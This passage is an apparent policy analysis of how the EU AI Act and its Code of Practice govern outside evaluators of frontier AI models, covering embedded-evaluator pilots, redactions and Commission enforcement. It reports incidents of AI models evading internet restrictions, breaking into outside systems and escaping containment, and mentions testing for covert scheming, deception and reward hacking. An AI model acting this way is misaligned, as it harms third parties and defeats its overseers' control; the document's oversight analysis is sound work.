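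Such rerouting can badly distort a test. Suppose the new model solves 80% of a set of tasks and the old one solves 50%. If the system sends 40% of the tasks to the old model, the combined score will be 68%, and an evaluator who does not know about the rerouting will underestimate the new model by 12 points. If the system reroutes every task, the evaluator tests only the old model.

Rerouting is a reasonable safeguard for the public because it lets people keep working without giving them the riskier model. It also shows why signatories promise in Measure 3.5 to give selected evaluators a version with the fewest safeguards. Not every organisation that publishes benchmark scores is entitled to that version under the measure, and the organisations in the article may never have applied for it, which they could have done only if Anthropic had told them how.

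### Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI

The Future of Life Institute's figures from 2025 are still a useful baseline for Google and xAI. Both companies had already given at least one outside evaluator access for roughly the period in the Code's example. But other evaluators may have had much less time, and long access to a heavily restricted model can be less useful than short access to a helpful-only version.

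Comparable figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI are hard to find, although they have made the same commitment as OpenAI for any model with systemic risk that they place on the EU market. The Code does not require them to publish who tested a model or for how long, so they may use outside evaluators without disclosing it. But nobody outside the companies and the AI Office can confirm that they use such evaluators on adequate terms.

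Microsoft's practice would be especially interesting because the company raised objections during the drafting. A public description of one of its evaluations would show whether it now treats outside testing as the default.

### Where are the criteria for applicants?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does not contain the selection criteria that Measure 3.5 requires signatories to publish. OpenAI's July 2026 statement on how it supports the Code describes its work with outside testers at some length but does not contain the criteria either. Published criteria from the other signatories are also hard to find.

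A signatory could have put its criteria somewhere less obvious, such as a help page or the application form for a research programme. That would comply with the wording, but the criteria would be of little use to researchers who could not find them. A red-teaming network is not a substitute, because the developer recruits the members for its own testing.

The publication of criteria may be the easiest part of the commitment to check, because the AI Office needs only to ask each signatory for a link. Judging whether three days was adequate for Apollo takes technical knowledge and confidential documents. Signatories have little basis for citing security or a shortage of evaluators as a reason not to publish, since a page of criteria reveals nothing about a model and doesn't oblige them to accept any particular applicant.

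Without criteria, the rest of Measure 3.5 is hard to use. A university team does not know whether it needs a security certificate, a publication record or a partner experienced in testing models. It also cannot show that a developer rejected it unfairly.

### Independent ratings

No widely used rating measures how well signatories comply with the Code's provisions on outside evaluators. The closest published ratings, from 2025, cover companies' written safety frameworks and their methods for drawing out a model's abilities.

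Rating a company's written framework can give a wrong impression of its outside testing. OpenAI would deserve a low mark for writing only that it "may" use external evaluators, but its public report on Astra describes five. A company with a detailed framework would get a high mark even if it had no recent evaluations. A useful rating would score the promise and the practice separately, and would record missing information as missing instead of assuming the worst.

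Raters also need more consistent documents to work from. Partnership on AI has asked for future versions of the Code to explain in more detail when signatories should publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports and what those summaries should contain. It also wants more guidance on external evaluation before and after release.

### The Signatory Taskforce

The signatories have set up the Signatory Taskforce to help them apply the Code consistently. The AI Office chairs it, and the European Commission publishes its rules of procedure and list of members. It would be a suitable forum for agreeing on what "adequate" access means or drafting common criteria for applicants.

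Its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, touched on this subject without settling it. CADE reports that the AI Office explained how developers can learn about risks by analysing how people use a model after release, and presented this as a complement to pre-release testing. Usage data can reveal things that no evaluator thought to test, such as a sudden rise in requests about a particular piece of industrial software. But only the developer holds the data, so outsiders cannot check its analysis the way they can repeat a test. CADE's account does not mention any discussion of evaluators' access, their testing time or the missing criteria.

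Participants in the same meeting discussed "marginal-risk" clauses. These clauses in a developer's framework allow it to consider going ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already deployed one that may be unsafe. The AI Office told signatories to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

These marginal-risk clauses could weaken the effect of an outside evaluation even when the developer accepts its findings. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model would help an amateur to produce a known pathogen. The developer would normally have to add safeguards or delay the release. Under such a clause, it could instead argue that a rival's model already offers the same help, so its own release would add little danger. To check this claim, the evaluator would have to test both models under the same conditions. Appendix 3.5 gives the evaluator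 access only to the developer's model, so it would have to apply to the rival for access to the other. The AI Office could ask any signatory that relies on such a clause to pay for an independent comparison.

### What only the AI Office can see

The public documents on Astra do not show which of the five evaluators OpenAI counts towards its duty under Appendix 3.5, why three days was enough for Apollo, whether anyone asked for activations, or how OpenAI dealt with the lack of an outside test for manipulation. The answers should be in the Model Report and its supporting records, which go to the AI Office, and the AI Office can ask for any that are missing.

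OpenAI's public *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises a longer Framework. The Astra card's section on safeguards summarises an internal report, which OpenAI keeps confidential partly because the details could help attackers. The card also summarises the outside evaluations, although OpenAI included some findings that reflected badly on the model and on the time OpenAI had allowed for testing.

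Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a working method for getting around a biological safety filter should not be public. But publishing the evaluator's name, the model versions it tested, the number of days it had and whether the developer approved its text would help an attacker very little. OpenAI has already published most of these facts about Apollo. If every signatory did the same for every evaluator, in one line of a table, outsiders could compare seven companies in a few minutes, and an evaluator offered three days could point to a rival developer that offered twenty.

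## Would evaluators working inside the companies get more than the Code requires?

They would get more in some ways. Evaluators inside a developer's offices can study models the company never sells, its training runs, and how it monitors its own AI agents, none of which the Code requires it to show them. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for this kind of work, and at least two of them will get more time than the 20 business days in the Code's example. But OpenAI decides what they see, and at least one of them is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models.

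### Models used only inside a company

Measure 1.2 of the Safety and Security chapter requires a signatory to complete the full risk assessment, including outside evaluation, at least before it releases a model. During development, the signatory only has to run lighter tests at points it chooses, for example after using a certain amount of training compute. These tests can be automated and need not follow Appendix 3, which contains the rules on outside evaluators.

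A developer could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before any outsider tested it. Suppose a developer finishes training a large model in January and uses it to write code and run experiments until September, when it releases a smaller model trained on the large one's outputs. Under Appendix 3.5, outside evaluators would test only the smaller model.

The gap is a little narrower than this suggests. Under Measure 1.2, if the lighter tests or a serious incident give cause for concern, the signatory should broaden or deepen its assessment, or carry out the full one. The full assessment would involve outside evaluators unless an exemption applied. But the signatory can still comply by doing more in-house testing instead.

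The AI Act may apply more broadly than the Code. Recital 97 exempts some models that a company uses purely for internal processes, but not models with systemic risk, which should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The AI Office could cite this when asking how a developer assessed a dangerous internal model, but could not easily use it to demand outside evaluators, because Article 55 does not mention them.

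In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also sabotage the training of its successor long before the public could use either. Many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

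### The first evaluators on site

Embedded evaluation is meant to fill this gap. The European Commission defines it as giving qualified independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

The earliest examples were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

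Evaluators do not always need to be on site to study internal models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and METR assessed each company as a whole. METR plans to repeat these assessments periodically instead of waiting for model releases. But each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

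When evaluators work on site, it is easier for a developer to share activations or internal reports with them securely. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Martino Lena points out that, a few days earlier, Anthropic had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for embedded evaluation.

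OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the most concrete promise. On 12 September, he said independent evaluators would get desks, badges and laptops, and the right to publish what they found. Ten days later, OpenAI said only that it might bring evaluators into its offices for the most sensitive work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). The company named no partners and set no access terms.

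Anthropic had already named an evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, which it would pay at least $1 billion over five years. In the same announcement, Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government funds, but that neither existed yet. Accenture was also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

This arrangement would be a hard case under the Code's definition of independence. The contract averages $200 million a year, a small share of Accenture's revenue, so Accenture could probably survive losing it. But Accenture might depend on Anthropic operationally if its programmers rely heavily on Claude Code. Faculty, the London firm that Accenture bought in January and that leads the evaluation work, could also depend on the contract much more than Accenture does.

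### The Forum's conditions and OpenAI's principles

On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators, with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Besides the conditions on payment and conflicts of interest, they want embedded evaluators to have:

- the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including to physical spaces, except where customers' and other third parties' data need protection;
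- candid, one-on-one conversations with relevant staff;
- prompt and unfiltered communication with the company's board;
- protection from retaliation, including funding that will continue after an unflattering report;
- the right to publish findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process.

A company could redact material only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. These conditions go well beyond the Code in most respects. For instance, the Code's signatories don't promise evaluators interviews or continued funding.

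OpenAI published its own principles four days after the letter. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan built around "safety cases", structured arguments that the company is managing an activity's risks adequately. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports each claim, whether staff followed the conditions of the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. They would also try to break the model's safeguards with "grey-box" access, a level between black-box and white-box access. OpenAI would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

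An assessor who only checks the company's claims could miss a risk that those claims don't cover. OpenAI's principles partly address this by calling for enough access to "identify risks we may have missed". In practice, assessors' ability to find such risks depends on how freely they can explore.

### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The tasks below come from that announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and from the assessors' own posts.

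| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Public and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring records |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Models' internals |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), including failures OpenAI missed | Versions saved during the run, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
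| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, with raw chains of thought; selected internal tests |

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. This is deeper access than most outside evaluators have had. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, for example. Goodfire will also examine the internals of closed models.

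The pilot does not replace outside evaluation under Appendix 3.5. The four tasks mostly concern alignment and monitoring, so they could give the AI Office evidence about loss of control but little about biological weapons. Goodfire's role may not count as evaluation under the Code. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal supports Goodfire's independence, but the possibility of a future sale could still influence its judgement.

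### How the terms compare with the Code

Transluce published its terms on 13 November in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo has described some of its own. The four agreements may differ.

| Subject | OpenAI's pilot | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | At least 20 business days for most tests before release; no minimum afterwards |
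| Payment | Transluce accepts none; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | No rule on fees; free access after release |
| Choice of staff | OpenAI approves each Transluce employee | Background checks for people who could access unreleased weights |
| Interviews | Apollo can talk freely only to pre-approved employees | No right to interviews |
| Disputes | Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee | No procedure |
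| Internal-only models | Transluce can test at least one but not publish the results | No duty to give access |

Transluce will work on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, though it can also use some of its own tools and tests. This arrangement protects OpenAI's models but could make it easier for OpenAI to watch the tests. Transluce's published terms do not mention a ban like the Code's on storing or analysing evaluators' tests before release.

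If OpenAI refuses a request for access, Transluce can appeal to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly, and it will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. This is better than Appendix 3.5, which provides no procedure for disputes, but the committee is still part of the organisation under assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators eventually be able to take serious, unresolved concerns to a government body.

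Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo could check the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If the logs didn't show it and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer had said. The rule guards against publishing casual remarks and misunderstandings. It also makes an employee's testimony least useful when no record supports it and the company would prefer to keep it quiet.

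OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, during which people may not take certain jobs. Barring evaluators from joining the developer would protect their independence, and barring them from joining a rival would protect the developer's secrets. The Code sets no cooling-off period and leaves such conflicts to the evaluator's own policy.

### Publication and the 30-business-day limit

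Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can disclose whether the restrictions "meaningfully" affected its conclusions. Apollo's terms are similar, and OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

The Code limits delays in publishing findings to 30 business days, with an exception. If OpenAI gave Transluce access to a released model under Measure 3.5, the limit and its exception should apply to Transluce's findings, whatever the pilot agreement allowed.

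This rule is harder to apply to redactions. A report can be published on time without its main evidence, and readers may then never be able to check it. The 30-day limit would lose much of its value if a developer could permanently remove any evidence it had not already made public. A sensible reading would treat permanently removing a finding about the released model as blocking publication, but would let the developer protect internal documents that Measure 3.5 does not entitle the evaluator to see.

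No such limit helps with internal-only models. If Transluce found that one of them deceived its supervisors, it could tell the board committee, which will receive the full, unredacted findings, but not the public. The published terms don't entitle the AI Office to a copy either. The pilot gives evaluators access to models that Appendix 3.5 can miss, but outsiders must rely on OpenAI's board to act on the results.

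### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity two months earlier, so he evidently thought a weaker arrangement was worth accepting as a start. Mowshowitz similarly welcomes the choice of credible evaluators, especially since OpenAI hosted them voluntarily, but concludes that the pilot does not fulfill Altman's promise.

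Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Von Arx argued that interviews help because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

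OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Starting small is reasonable because a new evaluator could come across trade secrets or customers' data by accident. That risk is a better reason to filter Slack than to withhold all of it. It is a weak reason to make employees go through the company before raising a concern, because those with the most to report may be the least willing to do that. The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, but its assessors still get deeper access to training and internal use than the Code would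 guarantee.

### Anthropic redacts METR's evidence

METR's assessment of Anthropic is a good test of what evaluators can publish about a commercially sensitive subject. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The assessment took about nine times as much work as METR's three-week assessment in March.

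METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

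There is a serious safety reason to withhold a better way to train models, because publishing it could speed up the race that worries safety researchers. But a company would also want to keep it secret for commercial reasons, and readers cannot tell which motive explains a particular redaction. The published analysis of benchmark scores gives estimates between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method. Those figures alone could reflect either a modest change or a dramatic one, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of material they cannot see.

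METR still disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's right to redact gave it control over much of the evidence, but did not prevent an unwelcome conclusion. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

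The AI Office normally receives Model Reports without commercial redactions. But METR studied the pace of research across a company rather than a single model being prepared for release, and the Code does not clearly require Anthropic to send such a study to the AI Office. If it did, the AI Office could check whether the redactions were justified without revealing anything to Anthropic's rivals.

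### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

Employees can also find it risky to speak to evaluators. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this account.

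Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI denies that it dismissed the researchers for raising safety concerns or speaking out. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a 2026 opinion article in Fortune by Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argued that the dismissals exposed the risks of self-policing. The public evidence does not show whether the researchers broke a reasonable confidentiality rule or whether OpenAI used the rule to punish them.

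Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced a pilot in which evaluators need its approval to speak freely to employees. An employee who hears about the dismissals and the pilot could reasonably conclude that it is safer to say little, though the timing does not prove that the two are connected.

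The Code offers such an employee little help, because its whistleblower example covers reports to the authorities, and METR is not an authority. A written list of what staff may tell evaluators, with a promise not to punish anyone who follows it, would protect employees and make real breaches of confidentiality easier to prove.

### The AI Office's questions and Hungary's proposal

On 27 November 2026, the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations. Applicants must submit proposals, which the AI Office will combine into a document for the selected participants to discuss. It especially welcomes organisations that have done such evaluations or plan to do so soon. These organisations know the practical problems, but they depend on developers for access and may hesitate to propose terms that developers would dislike.

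Besides asking how to build on the baseline qualifications for outside evaluators, the AI Office wants to know:

- whether evaluators should see internal-only models, deployment logs and incident records, and get advance notice of new training methods;
- whether evaluations should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term;
- how evaluators could widen the scope of an assessment once it has begun, and who would settle disputes;
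- on what grounds a developer could redact or delay a report, and for how long;
- whether evaluators need cooling-off periods or should rotate.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* already answers several of these questions. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Developers would have to give a specific reason for refusing any request for information and could redact only narrowly defined kinds of sensitive material. OpenAI's time-limited pilots fall well short of this, though they will show which requests a developer refuses in practice. Transluce's report will be especially useful for this, but Transluce's six weeks begin in early December, so the report may arrive too late for the workshop.

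The workshop cannot by itself add embedded evaluation to the Code, but its results could influence what access the AI Office considers "appropriate" and inform the Code's next review. The most useful change would be to require outside evaluation when a developer starts using a substantially more capable model internally, rather than at release, because the model may never be released.

Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed a more direct solution, which is for the EU to put its own safety teams inside frontier developers. These officials would not need a developer's goodwill to win their next contract, and they could report internal risks to the regulator without first negotiating publication rights. A draft American bill would similarly place government evaluators inside AI companies. The EU would have difficulty finding the staff. Placing two officials at each of the seven frontier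 developers that have signed the chapter would take up 14 of the 36 staff in the EU's evaluation unit, and two people could hardly match the expertise of the six that Apollo is sending to OpenAI.

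## What can the European Commission do if a signatory withholds access?

The Commission can demand information, test the model itself, require changes or a recall, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it can fine a developer only for breaking the AI Act, not for breaking the Code. This makes it easier to punish a developer that withholds access from the Commission than one that withholds it from an outside evaluator. By early December 2026, the AI Office had sent several sets of formal questions, some about outside evaluators, but there was no public sign of a fine.

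### A five-day evaluation

Suppose a signatory with an annual turnover of €20 billion releases a new model on 1 March 2027. The model is much better at hacking than the company's earlier models, so the exemption for similarly safe models does not apply. The signatory hired a qualified security firm to test it, but gave the firm only five business days and a rate-limited API. The firm asked for the model's chains of thought and a helpful-only version, and the signatory refused both requests.

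The firm reports that the model declined two-thirds of the exercises and that the firm could not find out what the model would otherwise have done. The signatory's own staff had tested a helpful-only version for six weeks and judged the risk acceptable.

### How would the AI Office find out?

The signatory has to disclose most of this itself. Its Model Report must describe the access given to the outside firm and to the signatory's own staff, so the firm's five days of API access would appear near the staff's six weeks with the helpful-only version. If the signatory is allowed to send the full report late, the AI Office might not read this until 22 March, three weeks after release.

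A less candid signatory might write only that the evaluator had "adequate API access". The evaluator could describe its access to the AI Office directly, but it would risk losing its next contract. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models.

Those downstream companies have a formal right to complain under Article 89 of the Act, but they would rarely know how much time an evaluator had. They also depend on the developer, which Uuk warned could respond to a complaint by worsening their access, raising prices or ending the service. Uuk asked the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential by default, but the final rules do not include this protection. If a downstream company's complaint started a case, the rules do allow that company to comment before the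 Commission closes it. The security firm would not have this right, because it does not build on the model.

The scientific panel is less likely to issue an alert at this stage. It needs reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and a short evaluation is not in itself such a risk. If the panel learned that the released model could break into hospital networks, it could issue an alert, and the poor outside evaluation would help explain how the developer had missed the danger.

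### Requesting information under Article 91

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that a developer must keep under the Act and any other information it needs to assess compliance. In this case, it might write on 5 April and ask for the firm's contract, its messages requesting more access, and the developer's reasons for refusing. It would also want to know what the in-house team had used.

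The AI Office called its first real requests "simple" requests for information. In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but may not give a misleading answer. The AI Act does not make this distinction, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar sequence, in which the Commission sends a second request if a company does not answer the first and can fine the company if it still does not reply.

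Suppose the signatory answers fully on 26 April, arguing that five days was enough because the firm reused existing tests, and that the helpful-only version was too dangerous to share. The AI Office finds neither argument convincing, since the firm had offered to work on the signatory's own computers. The Office now has good evidence that the signatory broke its promise under Appendix 3.5.

### The Commission must prove a breach of the Act

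That evidence is not enough for a fine. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
- fails to comply with a request for information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93;
- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

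Because the Code is not on the list, the Commission would have to show that the signatory broke Article 55, for example by not following state-of-the-art protocols in its evaluation or not properly assessing the risk of cyber attacks. The signatory would reply that Article 55 does not mention outsiders and that its own staff had tested the model for six weeks.

If the in-house work was good, this is a strong defence. The broken promise would still weaken the signatory's position, because it could no longer cite full adherence to the Code to show compliance. But a fine based only on the five days would be vulnerable in court. The Commission would have a much stronger case if it could show that the in-house team missed something an adequate outside evaluation would probably have found. It would need to test the model to show this.

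### Testing the model under Article 92

If the signatory's answers do not show whether it broke Article 55, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. The Commission set out the procedure in an implementing regulation, a set of detailed rules made under powers in the Act.

Under the European Commission's regulation, a decision requesting access must specify the tools, components, conditions and deadline. In May, the Commission might order the signatory to provide the released version, the helpful-only version and chains of thought within two weeks, and to keep them available for a month. The signatory could not comply by providing only the limited interface it gave the security firm.

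The Commission could also appoint outside experts. It can choose them through a call for expressions of interest, from a standing list compiled through such a call, from the scientific panel, or through public procurement. The signatory may submit reasoned objections to an expert's independence or competence but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may dismiss an expert if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria.

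The signatory could challenge the access decision in the EU courts and ask them to suspend it. If the signatory refused access, the Commission could fine it for the refusal itself, without having to settle what Article 55 requires of outside evaluation.

### What survived from the draft regulation?

The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and adopted the final text on 20 July. The draft listed access to model weights, hosting infrastructure and everything that the developer's employees can use, and the final text kept all three. The draft column below is based on PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) and, for the declaration of interests, on Uuk's comments.

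| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Adopted text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, source code and hosting infrastructure | Listed | Listed |
| Employee-level access | "all levels of access granted to employees" | Kept, and access "is not limited to" those levels |
| Logging of the Commission's tests | Developer may have to "disable and remove" it | Developer may have to disable it |
| Experts' contracts with developers | Previous 12 months | At least the previous 12 months |
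| Experts' declaration of interests | Not required | Required |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that the reference to employees set a different standard for each developer, because companies give their staff different levels of access. It wanted to limit the Commission to access that was necessary and proportionate to the evaluation. The adopted text requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which partly meets this objection. The association also complained that developers could not contest the terms before having to comply, and the final regulation contains no procedure for doing so.

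The employee standard is useful to the Commission because a developer's staff usually have whatever they need to test its models. In the hypothetical case, the signatory could hardly claim that the helpful-only version was too difficult to provide, since its own team had just used it for six weeks. Uuk wanted the regulation to mention such versions explicitly. The Commission did not add this, but the wording on employees should cover any version that staff can use.

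Uuk also asked for evaluations to last long enough for the complexity of the model and for the Commission to publish a summary of the findings, but the regulation requires neither. Even if the AI Office tested the signatory's model and found it dangerous, the security firm might never learn whether its doubts were justified.

### Changing or withdrawing the model under Article 93

Suppose the AI Office finishes testing in late June and finds that the helpful-only version can break into hospital networks. Its testers also get the released version to do this by splitting the task into small steps, a method the signatory's staff had never tried.

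Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The first option does not include Article 55, so the Commission could not use it to make the signatory repeat an inadequate outside evaluation. The Commission could require safeguards under the second option, because in this case its own evaluation has raised the required "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level.

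The Commission would probably get a proper outside evaluation through negotiation. Before requesting measures, it can start a structured dialogue with the signatory. The signatory might offer to add a new filter and give the security firm 20 business days with the helpful-only version to check whether the filter works. The Commission can make such commitments legally binding and close the case. If the signatory then broke them, the Commission could reopen the case without having to argue about what the Code means by "adequate".

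This is the most likely outcome for a first offence. The signatory avoids a fine, the firm gets the access it should have had in February, and the Commission does not have to test its reading of Article 55 in court. A developer could therefore wait until the AI Office complains before offering adequate access.

The Commission could also recall a model, but this is much less likely. At a press briefing on 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

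The Commission can act faster in an emergency by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety, and an initial look at the evidence must point to a breach of the Act. These measures can include keeping the model off the market. The hospital attacks might justify such an order, but five days of testing would not. Uuk asked the Commission to allow interim measures after proceedings open as well, but the final text provides for them only beforehand.

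### How large could the fine be?

If the negotiations failed, the Commission could open proceedings and send the signatory its preliminary findings, perhaps on 26 July. The signatory would have until at least 16 August to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. By then the model would have been on sale for five and a half months.

Retiring the model would not end the case. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and if the breach is continuing, that period starts when the breach ends. Each formal step, such as a request for information or access, restarts the five years. The total cannot exceed ten years, excluding any time the Commission's decision is before the EU's Court of Justice.

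The maximum fine for this signatory is €600 million, or about 11 days' turnover. (For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is more than 3% of its turnover.) Suppose the new model adds 10% to the signatory's revenue. The signatory could earn about €115 million more by cutting the outside evaluation from 20 business days to five and releasing the model three weeks earlier. The maximum fine would outweigh that gain if the signatory thought the chance of receiving it was more than about one in five.

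A first fine would probably be well below the maximum, so the chance of a fine would have to be higher to deter the signatory. On the other hand, the €115 million is revenue rather than profit, and a public investigation would drive away customers.

A one-off fine is also a weak way to make a company give access quickly. The EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets allow fines that keep growing until a company complies. The regulation on AI models mentions such "periodic penalty payments" in its rules on time limits, but neither it nor the Act specifies when the Commission can impose them or how large they can be. Uuk had pointed out this gap in the draft.

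### What has the AI Office enforced so far?

The AI Office's first requests, on 24 August 2026, concerned outside evaluators. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission was interested in how much access developers gave these evaluators and how companies dealt with outside safety recommendations. The requests also covered security and monitoring of models after release. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

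Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said some developers had not received the safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

On 14 October, Virkkunen again listed "external evaluation" among the subjects of the requests, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission has not published the questions or the answers, so it is unclear whether it asked about testing time, helpful-only versions or the missing criteria for applicants. Still, every developer that received the questions must now assume that the AI Office will compare its answers with its next Model Report.

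The AI Office then turned to safety incidents. It was investigating OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic over a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests.

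In November, the Commission pressed both companies for more detail. It asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had since changed, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Public descriptions of these questions do not mention outside evaluators, but the question about monitoring matters to evaluators who rely on chains of thought.

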